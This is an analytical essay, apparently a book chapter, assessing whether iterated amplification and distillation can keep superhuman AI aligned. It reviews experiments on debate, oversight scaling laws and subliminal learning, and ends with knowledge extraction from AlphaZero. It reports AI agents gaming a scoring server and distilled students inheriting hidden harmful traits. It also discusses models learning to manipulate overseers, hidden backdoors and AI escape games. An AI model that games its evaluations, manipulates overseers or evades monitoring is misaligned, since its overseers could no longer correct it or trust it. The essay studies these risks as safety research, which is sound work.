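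A later experiment tested whether people could check an argument in pieces, which is closer to what an overseer does. Ought (2020) had experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and write clearly true or clearly false claims about them. An expert defended each claim, including the false ones, with a small tree of subclaims and quotations, and another expert added quotations meant to rebut it. Judges who hadn't read the review then rated one step at a time without seeing the others. If any step looked weak, the claim counted as false.

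The analysis covered 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. Judges who saw a claim with no evidence did no better than chance. With the deepest trees, which averaged about four steps, the combined verdicts were right 69% of the time. The method accepted 11 claims, ten of them true, but rejected the other 14 true claims.

Even this modest success should be discounted. Judges disagreed so widely about the same step that the result depended on how Ought combined their ratings, and Ought chose the best-performing rule after seeing the data. Other reasonable rules scored 55% and 59%, while calling every claim false would have scored 51%. The data also didn't show whether deeper trees beat shallow ones, which matters a great deal for IDA because it is supposed to reach harder questions by using deeper trees. Depth also adds chances for error here, because a sound argument fails if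 judges wrongly reject any one of its steps.

The mistakes resemble the translation problem. One expert defended the false claim that a film was about high-school activists by quoting passages that called the characters "kids" and "brats". The review made clear in several places that they were older, since one had finished college, but no short quotation showed this. Another reviewer's praise for a film came through in a paragraph as a whole, but no single sentence conveyed much of it. Many individual steps were also still too complicated, and judges often failed to notice that crucial evidence was missing. Ought suggested using larger trees and letting critics explain in their own words what was missing.

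None of these tasks needed a genius. Anyone who read the whole review could have judged the claims, so the experiment measured how much people lose by splitting up an easy task, and they lost a lot. Neither of Ought's tests got far enough to show whether splitting up a hard task can make it possible.

### Tests with AI models

Language models have since made larger experiments easier to run. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the puzzle takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model produced one move, and for each step the system sampled answers until one led the others by a fixed number of votes.

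If a call is right with probability p and errors are independent, a vote that stops at a lead of k picks the right move with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1 - p)^k}$$

when there is only one wrong answer to compete with. At 99% accuracy, a single call per move would have essentially no chance of finishing the puzzle. A lead of three would give about a 34% chance of finishing without a mistake, and a lead of four about 99%. The system did finish, with no errors.

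Long chains of steps therefore needn't fail from accumulated errors, which had been a reasonable fear about IDA. But the researchers had given the model the strategy for choosing each move, so it only had to carry out the steps accurately. In Zhu's terms, this is strong evidence that a chain of a million easy steps can be carried out reliably, but it isn't evidence about who would find the chain.

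A team that has to find its own ideas is a better test. For Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model on the judgements of a weaker one. Each copy had its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings with the rest, storage for code, and a server that scored its ideas. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

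$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{trained strong model} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{best possible strong model} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

For example, if the weak teacher scores 60 on a test and the strong model could score at most 80, a strong model that scores 70 has recovered half the gap.

Two human researchers spent seven days on four promising methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. The nine copies reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. The result is striking beside Yudkowsky's challenge, which was also to invent a way to train neural networks. But the copies already knew calculus and most of the relevant literature from direct training, while Yudkowsky's agents had to start from arithmetic and had only a day.

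How the copies worked together is more informative for IDA than their score. Anthropic gave each of the nine copies a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting parts of the data. In a run without these starting points, all the copies quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though still almost three times as much as the people. A tree of a billion copies could have the same problem on a much larger scale, and in HCH the person who asks the questions would have to supply the variety.

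The copies also progressed much less when the researchers made them follow a fixed sequence of proposing, planning and then coding. Left alone, they ran small trials first and put more work into the ideas that survived. That fits Wentworth's view that people often split work in the wrong places. It also suggests that the decomposition a human overseer finds natural may be worse than the one a capable model would choose, so insisting on readable steps could make the model less capable.

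Anthropic suggests that a large volume of ideas might make up for a lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth trying. This is the most direct support for the universality claim in any of these experiments, because many attempts would replace a gifted researcher's judgement. But the approach worked where a server could score every attempt, as the rules of Go scored AlphaGo Zero's games. Some copies tried to game even that score. One used the fact that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and had the strong model pick that answer and ignore the teacher. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries.

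The ideas also worked unevenly in new settings. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, tasks that the copies hadn't worked on. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training systems, it found no statistically significant improvement. It attributes this partly to a simple scoring method and to having tested only one idea. It's unclear whether a human expert with good taste would have seen which methods were too closely fitted to two small models.

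Judgement seems to matter more when there is no score to optimise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), agents pursued research questions whose original authors could assess the work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish much, and the rejections reflect the assessors' own standards as well as the quality of the work. Still, sceptics of factorisation would predict this pattern, in which agents handle the well-defined pieces well but fail at deciding what those pieces should add up to.

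The remaining evidence compares models of different strength. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, ran several models on its FrontierMath Erdős problems with the same budget for each. A stronger model solved problems that weaker ones did not. These runs don't test Zhu's claim, because it gives the weaker reasoner 100 times as long at every step. The weaker models might have matched the stronger one with 100 times the budget, with 10,000 times, or not at all. To find out, somebody would have to keep the weaker model fixed, raise its budget by factors of 100, and see whether it ever solves the problems it missed.

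## Does alignment survive repeated amplification and distillation?

Even a team that can reach any insight is useless as an overseer if it no longer works for the people who built it. The inductive argument for IDA assumes that aligned copies form an aligned team, and that this team can train an aligned successor. Either assumption could fail in any round, and IDA may need dozens of rounds.

### Good intentions in a large team

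Yudkowsky pressed Christiano to describe a large amplified team before distillation. Christiano described people who each live for one day and pass around other people's phone numbers, with nobody aware of the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In Searle's experiment, a person who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols, producing fluent replies to questions in Chinese. The person doesn't understand the conversation, so their taste in food would have no effect on a meal ordered through those replies.

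Yudkowsky argued that good intentions have the same limit, because agents can apply their values only to things they understand. Suppose a thousand kind people each carry out one small step of a calculation that designs a neural network. None of them could tell if the design were harmful. Letting them depart from the rules wouldn't help, because they wouldn't know when to. Aligned members are therefore not enough to make a team aligned, and Yudkowsky didn't know what else Christiano was relying on.

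Christiano replied that his argument never assumed that combining aligned parts produces an aligned whole. In his view, misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures, in which a process searches for whatever scores well and finds harmful ways to do it. He wants to start with weak agents that do no harmful searching, combine them in a way that increases their ability without introducing such a search, and repeat. The thousand people would then be dangerous only if their steps together formed a harmful search that nobody was directing.

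Nobody has shown that a team can become much more capable under this restriction. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano describes how easily a harmful search could begin. A team asks, "What does the user want?" and gets back a description of the user's values. It then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Both questions are innocent, but the team is now optimising for a fixed description that may be wrong, and has no reason to check with the user. To avoid this, H has to know which kinds of optimisation cause trouble. Christiano thought a sufficiently paranoid person might manage it, but he mostly counted on theoretical progress.

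Eric Langlois, who won $3,000 in Christiano's *Prize for probable problems*, thought H would be tempted into such a search. If H keeps asking what an action would lead to and how good that outcome would be, the team is already searching, and the search will go wrong wherever H misjudges an outcome. Langlois doubted anyone could write down the rules H would need to follow.

It isn't clear what preserving alignment would require. Stuart Armstrong points out in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* that most systems are aligned only for certain tasks and at certain levels of power. A spam filter, for example, is aligned as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages. Testing whether A[n+1] is still aligned on A[n]'s tasks is fairly easy, but A[n+1] will get larger tasks and more options. If a model estimates the cost of tram lines honestly, we still don't know how it would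 behave if it could choose a city's transit policy and sign the contracts.

Wei Dai replied to Armstrong that Christiano's chain is meant to pass on corrigibility, which might tolerate more errors than a set of values. He added that corrigibility might, on closer study, turn out to be just as hard to learn. Armstrong's objection still partly applies to corrigibility, since a model that defers to people when it has little power may not do so when it has more.

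### Persuasive errors

Wentworth's worry about large teams applies even if no member is badly motivated and no single search is harmful. Suppose a copy far down the tree ignores its task and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know X, with an argument for X. If the argument is convincing, each copy above passes it up, so more persuasive messages travel further whether or not they are true.

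In a tree 30 levels deep where every copy asks two sub-questions, the bottom level has about a billion copies. If one in ten million of them makes a persuasive mistake, there are about a hundred such mistakes. An ordinary mistake that each reader passes on half the time has about a one in a billion chance of reaching the top, while a persuasive one that each reader passes on 95% of the time has a 21% chance. The few errors that reached the person at the top would therefore be the ones people find hardest to reject.

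Armstrong describes a similar selection between rounds. Suppose H asks several copies of A[n] for a plan and stops as soon as one produces a plan H likes. Distillation then rewards A[n+1] for quickly producing plans that H accepts. Armstrong thought a few more rounds of this could produce models extremely good at manipulating H. Looking for corrupted copies could make the manipulation worse, because H would be selecting for models that look uncorrupted.

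One commenter suggested to Wentworth that a team could spend 90% or 99% of its effort checking its own members and improving their reasoning. Wentworth answered that these tasks seemed about as hard as alignment. Another commenter proposed giving the copies a laboratory, since experiments would catch some persuasive errors. Experiments would help test claims about physics or software, but they couldn't easily show what users would want if they understood a situation better.

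### Security amplification

Christiano proposes security amplification as a remedy. He calls a series of messages an attack if it makes an agent stop cooperating. Since voting can't stop an attack that fools every copy of an agent, he hopes to split questions so finely that no copy sees enough of an attack to fall for it. In one of his examples, an agent fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". If different copies handled different words, and another copy learned only that the sentence denied some activity, together they might work out the meaning without any copy reading the phrase.

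To make this idea more precise, Christiano measures the complexity of a query Q by how unlikely it is to come up:

$$k(Q) = -\log_2 \mu(Q)$$

Here μ(Q) is the probability that a sensible process for generating random queries produces Q. Half the time, this process generates another query and picks one of the subqueries that would help answer it. "When did this happen?" is a simple query because it helps answer many different questions. If every question has N subqueries, a subquery is simpler than its parent as long as nobody could guess the parent from it with a probability above 1/(2N). With 16 subqueries the limit is 1 in 32, so each subquery has to leave out about five bits of information about its parent.

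If the simplest possible attack is more complex than the simplest questions, repeated splitting should break every attack into harmless pieces. Christiano thought developers could partly test this. Ten people each generating a query every 30 seconds would produce about two million in a year. By focusing on suspicious queries, they could learn as much as from at least ten times as many random ones. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random queries would contain no attack, but not that 10³⁰ would.

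Christiano said that this couldn't be the right definition of complexity, so the calculation only shows what a proof might look like. Splitting the work also loses the translator's unspoken skill if no one on the team ever reads a whole sentence. After enough rounds, the team might only be able to recommend a dictionary instead of translating.

Langlois won his prize for a further objection, that an input might make the whole team carry out a computation of the attacker's choice even if no attack works on any single copy. This resembles return-oriented programming, in which hackers build a new program from pieces of code already on the victim's computer. William Saunders added that limiting what each copy sees could make such an attack harder for the team to detect.

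Christiano later wrote that meta-execution, the splitting procedure he had proposed, can't work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible. Security amplification also doesn't fully fit Wentworth's case, because Wentworth's persuasive messages start inside the team. Christiano thought security amplification could probably protect whole groups from such messages too, but said the question felt complicated and confusing and that he lacked the tools to analyse it.

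### X and only X

Distillation can fail even if the team being distilled is perfectly aligned. Yudkowsky gives the example of the Rubik's Cube program that also sends phone signals. He calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem, because developers can easily test whether a system does X but not whether it does nothing else. Careful developers have to solve this new problem, which less careful ones can skip by training on X alone. Yudkowsky thought such difficulties could easily add two years to a project.

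Perfect imitation would avoid the problem. An exact copy of a trustworthy engineer would be no more likely than the engineer to hide a transmitter in a program. Yudkowsky considered perfect imitation the most interesting idea in Christiano's approach, because it avoids the usual dangers of training a system to maximise someone's approval.

Both men agreed that perfect imitation was out of reach. Imitating someone exactly is usually harder than outperforming them. Yudkowsky gave the example of Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Go master. It is easier to build a program that beats him than one whose moves a scholar couldn't tell from his. To imitate a person in every respect, a model would need all the person's abilities as well as the ability to imitate. It might have to be smarter than anyone alive, and developers would need a way to align it before they could use it in IDA.

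The safety of an imperfect copy depends on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky would largely trust a copy of Christiano that was exactly like him but five IQ points less intelligent. He wouldn't trust a copy merely because nobody could tell it apart from Christiano in conversation, since it could still differ from him in any way that people can't detect.

Comparing a copy with real people wouldn't reliably reveal rare sabotage either. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an amplified team sends a quadrillion messages, and a dishonest predictor needs to corrupt only a billion of them. It can do this while assigning only 0.0001% less probability to what people really write than an honest predictor would. A million comparisons would shift the odds against it by a factor of only about 2.7. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 would take about seven million, each requiring a full day of human thought.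 Christiano guessed that a better method could rule out each bad predictor with a small, fixed number of samples, though he had become pessimistic about training many predictors and comparing them.

Christiano therefore relied on other ways to solve X-and-only-X. Informed oversight would let a smarter team find out whether the model had chosen an action for a harmful side effect. Other methods would look for situations in which the model behaves badly, or prove that there are none. He expected the copies to make many mistakes and hoped that being much less intelligent than a person wouldn't make them less aligned. The safety argument therefore depends mainly on oversight and doesn't require accurate imitation.

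### How errors add up

If each model got its alignment only by inheriting it from its predecessor, and this worked 99% of the time, only about 37% of chains of models would still be aligned after 100 rounds. The plan in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* therefore relies on fresh oversight in every round.

Even mediocre oversight can be enough if the team has repeated chances to catch every flaw. Suppose each round gives a sound model a 1% chance of developing a flaw, and the team then has a 50% chance of finding and removing any flaw present, whether new or old. The share of flawed models settles at about 1%, so about 99% of chains would be sound after 100 rounds.

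But copies of the flawed model make up most of the team that judges its successor. If they share the flaw or protect it, the team can catch it only in the round when it first appears. The chance that a lasting flaw enters is then 0.5% per round, and only about 61% of chains get through 100 rounds without one. The team would need to catch 90% of new flaws to raise that share to 90%. Independent overseers, including people and models with different training, are therefore very valuable because they might catch an old flaw that the copies miss or protect.

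A stronger overseer might also be more aligned than the one before it. One commenter doubted this, but another replied that a more powerful model can be better at finding inputs on which a system misbehaves. So the argument from compounding errors doesn't settle whether alignment would improve or get worse from round to round.

### What passes from teacher to student

Distillation can lose a teacher's good properties. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) tested eight methods for making models ignore misleading cues, such as a background that often appears with a certain label. After ordinary distillation, students often relied on these cues more than their teachers did. The improvements survived best when teacher and student were similar in size, which is mildly encouraging for a method that proceeds in small steps. However, the study covered only narrow skills and did not test whether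 anything like corrigibility survives distillation.

Distillation can also pass on properties that nobody can see in the training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. They told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed everything but the numbers from its answers and trained a student on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answered "cat".

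Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, found that students pick up a teacher's hidden traits more strongly when they train on more of its data. They gave a teacher an "evil" prompt, had it produce data unrelated to that prompt, and removed explicit traces of the trait. A student trained on a normal teacher's data gave unsafe answers to 2.0% of test prompts, according to AI judges. For students of the evil teacher, the rate was 10.7% after 10,000 examples, 23.0% after 20,000 and 33.7% after 40,000. Human judges found slightly higher rates. A small trial run could therefore fail to reveal a problem that appears in full training.

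Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trace it to LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when its system prompt matched the one from training, but in 12.9% without a system prompt, close to the original model's 8.9%.

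Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) nevertheless found the effect in a much smaller model after training all its weights, as reported in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They also found it, though far weaker, between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs. When teacher and student began as the same model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% of students did, typically by less than one point.

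IDA would be most exposed to this problem if A[n+1] started from the same weights as A[n], or from the same base model. Starting from A[n]'s weights might also help preserve good properties, since starting the student from the teacher's weights was one of three remedies that worked in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* The problem remains when the teacher grades the student's own writing, as an IDA overseer would. *Distill to Detect* (2026) found that a version of this method instilled a hidden bias with fewer samples than training on a fixed set of the teacher's outputs.

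Subliminal learning can only transmit misalignment the teacher already has, so if every model in the chain were aligned, there would be nothing harmful to pass on. But it means people can't make a suspect teacher's data safe by reading it and removing everything that looks bad. They would have to test the student's behaviour or examine its internals.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Fresh oversight requires a team that can find the flaw in a bad argument. In debate, a related proposal, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, and each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. In 2020 Beth Barnes and her colleagues described a serious problem, called the obfuscated arguments problem, that they had found in debates between people. A dishonest debater could build an argument from many plausible steps, at least one of them wrong, so that neither debater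 knew which.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates the problem of obfuscated arguments with prime numbers. Suppose a debater claims that a huge number is prime, but it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into a thousand ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The opponent can use a quick test to show that the number isn't prime, but can't find the factor. If the judge will check only one range, the opponent has a one in a thousand chance of picking the range that contains the factor.

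In this example, the quick test reveals that the argument is flawed. A question about economic policy may have no such test, and the judge can't distinguish an argument with a hidden flaw from an equally long sound one. An IDA team faces the same difficulty whenever it combines many sub-answers, because honest copies might produce a flawed argument by accident.

In prover-estimator debate, one AI, the prover, splits the question into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability instead of having to find the false one. The prover then has to pick a claim and argue that the estimator's probability is too high or too low. In the prime number example, the estimator could give each of the thousand claims a 99.9% chance of being true. If the claims were independent, they would all be true only 37% of the time, so the argument wouldn't establish its conclusion. A prover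 who doesn't know where the factor is would have no basis for challenging any of the estimates.

The guarantee holds only for stable arguments, whose conclusions don't change much when the probabilities of individual steps are slightly wrong. A long mathematical proof can be correct and still fail this condition, because one false step would invalidate it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists another protocol with mathematical guarantees, doubly-efficient debate, which aims to let an honest debater win without far more computation than the dishonest one. These results describe ideal players and don't establish that training will produce them, or that a human judge will follow the rules correctly.

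### How far an overseer can reach

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how well weaker models oversee stronger ones. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight. They gave each model an Elo score for each role and compared these with its general Elo score from a public chatbot ranking. They then estimated what would happen in a chain where each successful Guard makes the next model trustworthy enough to be the next Guard.

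| Game | What the Guard must do | Estimated success when the final model is 400 points above the first Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the debater who is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Vote out a secret enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

The result for Debate looks best, but a judge would be right 50% of the time by guessing. All four estimates already use the best number of steps for each game, and success generally falls as the gap grows. Engels and colleagues calculated the figures from curves fitted to single games and didn't run the chains.

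Their mathematics shows why the number of steps matters. If E_G and E_H are the scores of Guard and Houdini in one game, the Guard wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

and the chance that the entire chain succeeds is the product of these probabilities. Suppose a Guard has an 800-point advantage in the game over a Houdini with the same general ability, both roles benefit equally from more ability, and the final model is 800 points above the first Guard. The formula then gives the following results:

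| Steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 90.9% | 82.6% |
| 5 | 97.5% | 88.3% |
| 20 | 98.8% | 77.9% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 35.3% |

Smaller steps help at first because each Guard faces a weaker opponent. Eventually they hurt, because they require a longer chain, and each added step can fail. Even a Guard that faces its equal fails about 1% of the time. In games where a Houdini has the advantage over an equally capable Guard, Engels and colleagues found that a single step usually worked better than a longer chain.

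These figures don't directly test IDA, whose overseer is a team. If amplification raised every Guard's score by 400 points in this example, the chance of completing 100 steps would rise from 35% to 90%. The formula also treats any failure as final, whereas a later overseer might repair it. But failures in a real chain may be linked, and the Houdinis played a deceptive AI only because a prompt told them to.

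The games also give some reason for hope. In Debate and Wargames, greater capability helped the Guards but did little for the Houdinis. In Backdoor Code it helped the Houdinis more than the Guards, but mainly because they wrote more backdoors that worked. Working backdoors written by more capable Houdinis were no more likely to get past the Guard. But the backdoors were short and often obvious to people, so this may not be true of attacks spread across a large program.

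### Problems that direct training shares

Only some of these failures are specific to amplification. A Chinese Room Bureaucracy and the selection of persuasive messages both require a large team whose members see small parts of the work, which a single model trained directly doesn't have. Obfuscated arguments affect any method in which a judge must trust a long chain of reasoning, including debate, but IDA is especially vulnerable because it relies on such chains in every round.

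The X-and-only-X problem is a risk for almost any trained model. A predictor that forecasts well may also have learned something its developers didn't want, and they won't be able to tell from its score. Subliminal learning is a risk when developers train one model on another's outputs. A model trained only on human writing and measurements would avoid it, but distilling that model into a cheaper one would reintroduce the risk.

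The widening gap between overseer and model is also a problem for direct training if people have to judge what the model does. IDA tries to divide the gap into smaller steps, while unaided people supervising a directly trained superhuman agent face the whole gap at once. To do better than the first row of the table, they would need another source of evidence, such as the model's internals.

Compounding errors mostly affect IDA, and one proposed alternative is to amplify only once. Developers would assemble one very large team and distil it into a single model, so errors could not build up over repeated rounds. But in the doubling scheme described earlier, twenty rounds are equivalent to about a million people, and a single round would need all of them, or imitations that were inexpensive to run and already trustworthy. Langlois asked why, if distillation could be proved to preserve corrigibility,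 developers shouldn't distil corrigibility directly from a person into a powerful model. Another commenter agreed that they should if they could, but IDA assumes that training a trustworthy model is easier with a more powerful, trustworthy overseer.

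## How much superhuman knowledge has been extracted?

Training one model directly avoids a long chain of successors, but it helps people only if they can extract what the model has learned. Much of what researchers have found inside neural networks is knowledge people already had. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that even AlphaZero, which learned chess without seeing a human game, developed many human chess concepts, and that researchers could estimate these concepts accurately from its network's internal activations.

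Knowledge that only the machine has is harder to find. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, call it M − H, where M is the machine's knowledge and H is human knowledge. They looked for such knowledge in AlphaZero and tried to teach it to four of the world's best chess players. Their work, first described in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), is the clearest case so far of people learning something new from a network's internals.

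### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

In this study, a concept is a direction in the network's internal space, like the vector for boldness in Carter and Nielsen's font tool. They found that vector by comparing bold fonts with ordinary ones. But people can't collect examples of a concept they don't know, so Schut and colleagues got their examples from AlphaZero's search.

Before each move, AlphaZero searches many possible continuations and settles on one. The researchers compared this line of play with one that the search had rated lower. If a concept motivates the plan, its trace should be stronger at every step of the preferred line. Let $z_t^{+}$ be the network's activations after t moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ the activations after t moves of the other. The researchers looked for a vector v that solves

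$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

The quantity $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the sizes of v's entries, and keeping it small pushes most entries to zero. Suppose each position produced only three activations, and only the second was higher throughout the preferred line. The solution would then use the second activation and ignore the others. (A vector of zeros also satisfies the inequalities, so the calculation needs a further condition to exclude it.)

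Many vectors fit a single pair of lines, so the researchers added inequalities for weaker lines that branch off one or more moves later. They reversed the inequalities for plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, and ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally.

They also wanted ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training, so they took positions from its games where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. With that gap, the stronger version would score about 61% against the weaker one.

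To decide which layers to search, Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and counted the independent directions in the activations. At the end of the network's main body, they found 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters' games. In the layer that chooses moves, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. The positions themselves had almost equal counts, 728 and 730, so the difference doesn't seem to come from AlphaZero reaching more varied positions.

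This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games lack, but a direction isn't necessarily a concept. The comparison also measures what grandmasters play rather than what they understand, and a player might know an idea well but rarely get the chance to use it.

### Filtering for teachability and novelty

The method produces many vectors, but some represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each concept could improve another player's moves. For each concept, they collected prototypes, which are positions where its vector fits AlphaZero's preferred plan. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in less than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of the prototypes, and tested it on the rest.

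Students that studied a concept's prototypes more quickly learned to handle new examples of it than students that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. In some cases, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play training to reach. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The novelty filter asked whether a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept vector from the k main directions in human games, and then from the k main directions in AlphaZero's games:

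$$\text{novelty}(k) = \text{error using human games} - \text{error using AlphaZero's games}$$

If the errors were 0.30 and 0.22, for example, the novelty would be 0.08. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every k they tried. This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability test. Out of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the teachability test and 17 or 18 would pass both.

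Many of the rejected vectors may have been familiar ideas or accidents of a single position, so the high rejection rate doesn't show that most of AlphaZero's knowledge is too alien for people. People may still be unable to learn a concept that passed, because the student was an earlier version of the same program and already represented chess in much the same way as its teacher.

### Teaching four grandmasters

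All four players were current or former world champions, ranked in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players. Because each puzzle took so long to analyse, each player studied only three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set.

The players first tried to solve about four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them in words or told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

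| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying the examples and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. That is a large gain for people who have spent their lives on chess and had little time to study the examples.

One puzzle shows what they were learning. The grandmaster chose the natural move, developing White's bishop to e3. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, where a black pawn can attack it by advancing to h6, and then retreats to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king slightly exposed. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, usually valued at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White comes out of this trade better if the pawn is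 on h6 and loses otherwise.

Chess players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. The new part here seems to be combining the two for a long-term advantage instead of an immediate attack. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles at first and two of four new ones afterwards.

The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks from the totals. Of the 13 concepts, players improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be gains about 5.5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But if each concept counts as a separate result, that average and mix of gains, ties and losses imply a standard error of at least about 0.3. The average would then be less than three times its standard error,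 which is suggestive but not conclusive for such a small sample.

The study also describes no human control group, although the researchers did compare the AI students with students trained on random positions. A similar group of grandmasters could have studied surprising AlphaZero moves that had no concept in common. Without that comparison, the results don't rule out that the players mainly learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think experienced players may be less susceptible to it because they already look for unusual ideas. Differences in difficulty between the two sets of puzzles could also have affected the scores.

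Other researchers can't repeat the extraction exactly, because DeepMind hasn't released AlphaZero's code or games. But they could give the published puzzles to more players, including a control group, which would settle much of the doubt about the teaching.

### A skill without an explanation

Even if the players did learn new concepts, nobody can say precisely what those concepts are. Schut and colleagues describe the one behind the bishop puzzle as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of pieces. A strong player couldn't choose a move from that description. They concede that it may not be clear what the puzzles for this concept have in common. They also mapped its connections to known concepts and found links to controlling space and recapturing pieces, but these links explain the concept only a little.

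The players also learned from AlphaZero's moves rather than its activations. The vectors were used only to select and group the examples. The method therefore differs considerably from pure microscope AI, although chess moves pose little risk. Because there was no control group, we also can't rule out that players might have learned as much from surprising moves chosen at random. In that case, the work on the network's internals would have added little to the old practice of studying a stronger player's games.

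So the result is better evidence that we can find useful knowledge in a network than that we can check one for hidden optimisation. A chess player can benefit from a skill that nobody can put into words, but a developer couldn't learn what a component does from a feeling for the right move in similar positions.

Still, the chess results are somewhat encouraging for Olah's hope that people can learn concepts from models past human level. The grandmasters described the ideas as complicated and hard to spot, but they seemed to understand them after seeing examples. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people partly because it places less weight on the value of pieces and switches more easily between sides of the board. If so, its advantage comes partly from ignoring habits that usually serve people well. Players could unlearn such a habit much more easily than they could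 learn a concept with no human counterpart. We can't tell from the study how many concepts with no human counterpart it missed because of its filters and its reliance on linear directions.

### Models of proteins

Extracted knowledge would be more valuable in science than in chess, but it's also harder to confirm. A chess program can evaluate an unfamiliar move in seconds, while testing a new claim about a disease may require a new study.

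Protein language models learn to predict missing parts of a protein's sequence, without labels for what the protein does. In *InterPLM* (2025), Elana Simon and James Zou examined one such model, ESM-2, with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. The pair found up to 2,548 features per layer that matched known biological concepts, such as the sites where a protein binds to other molecules. By comparison, at most 46 individual neurons per layer had a clear match.

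The matches show that the model had learned a lot of real biology from sequences alone, but the researchers could recognise it only because biologists already knew it. A smaller part of what they found may be new. Some features seemed coherent but matched nothing in the databases, and others pointed to proteins whose entries lacked an expected label. Finding a missing label is useful, but it only extends a known category to one more protein. An unmatched feature could be a discovery or a pattern in the data with no biological meaning, and researchers would have to study the proteins themselves to find out which.

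This is generally the case in science. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) sort interpretability research by how precisely it recommends an action and how well that action has been tested. They place the AlphaZero study among the examples that do well on both, and several 2025 proposals for verifying scientific models among those that are precise but untested. They say their successful examples make up a relatively small fraction of the literature.

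Some of the reasons they give are unrelated to how alien a model's concepts are. Journals and conferences accept papers on new methods without requiring evidence that the methods are useful, and many studies use small models and simplified tasks. Most methods also need access to a model's weights, which companies usually keep private for their strongest models. As a result, people who know a subject well enough to recognise a discovery often can't look inside the model.

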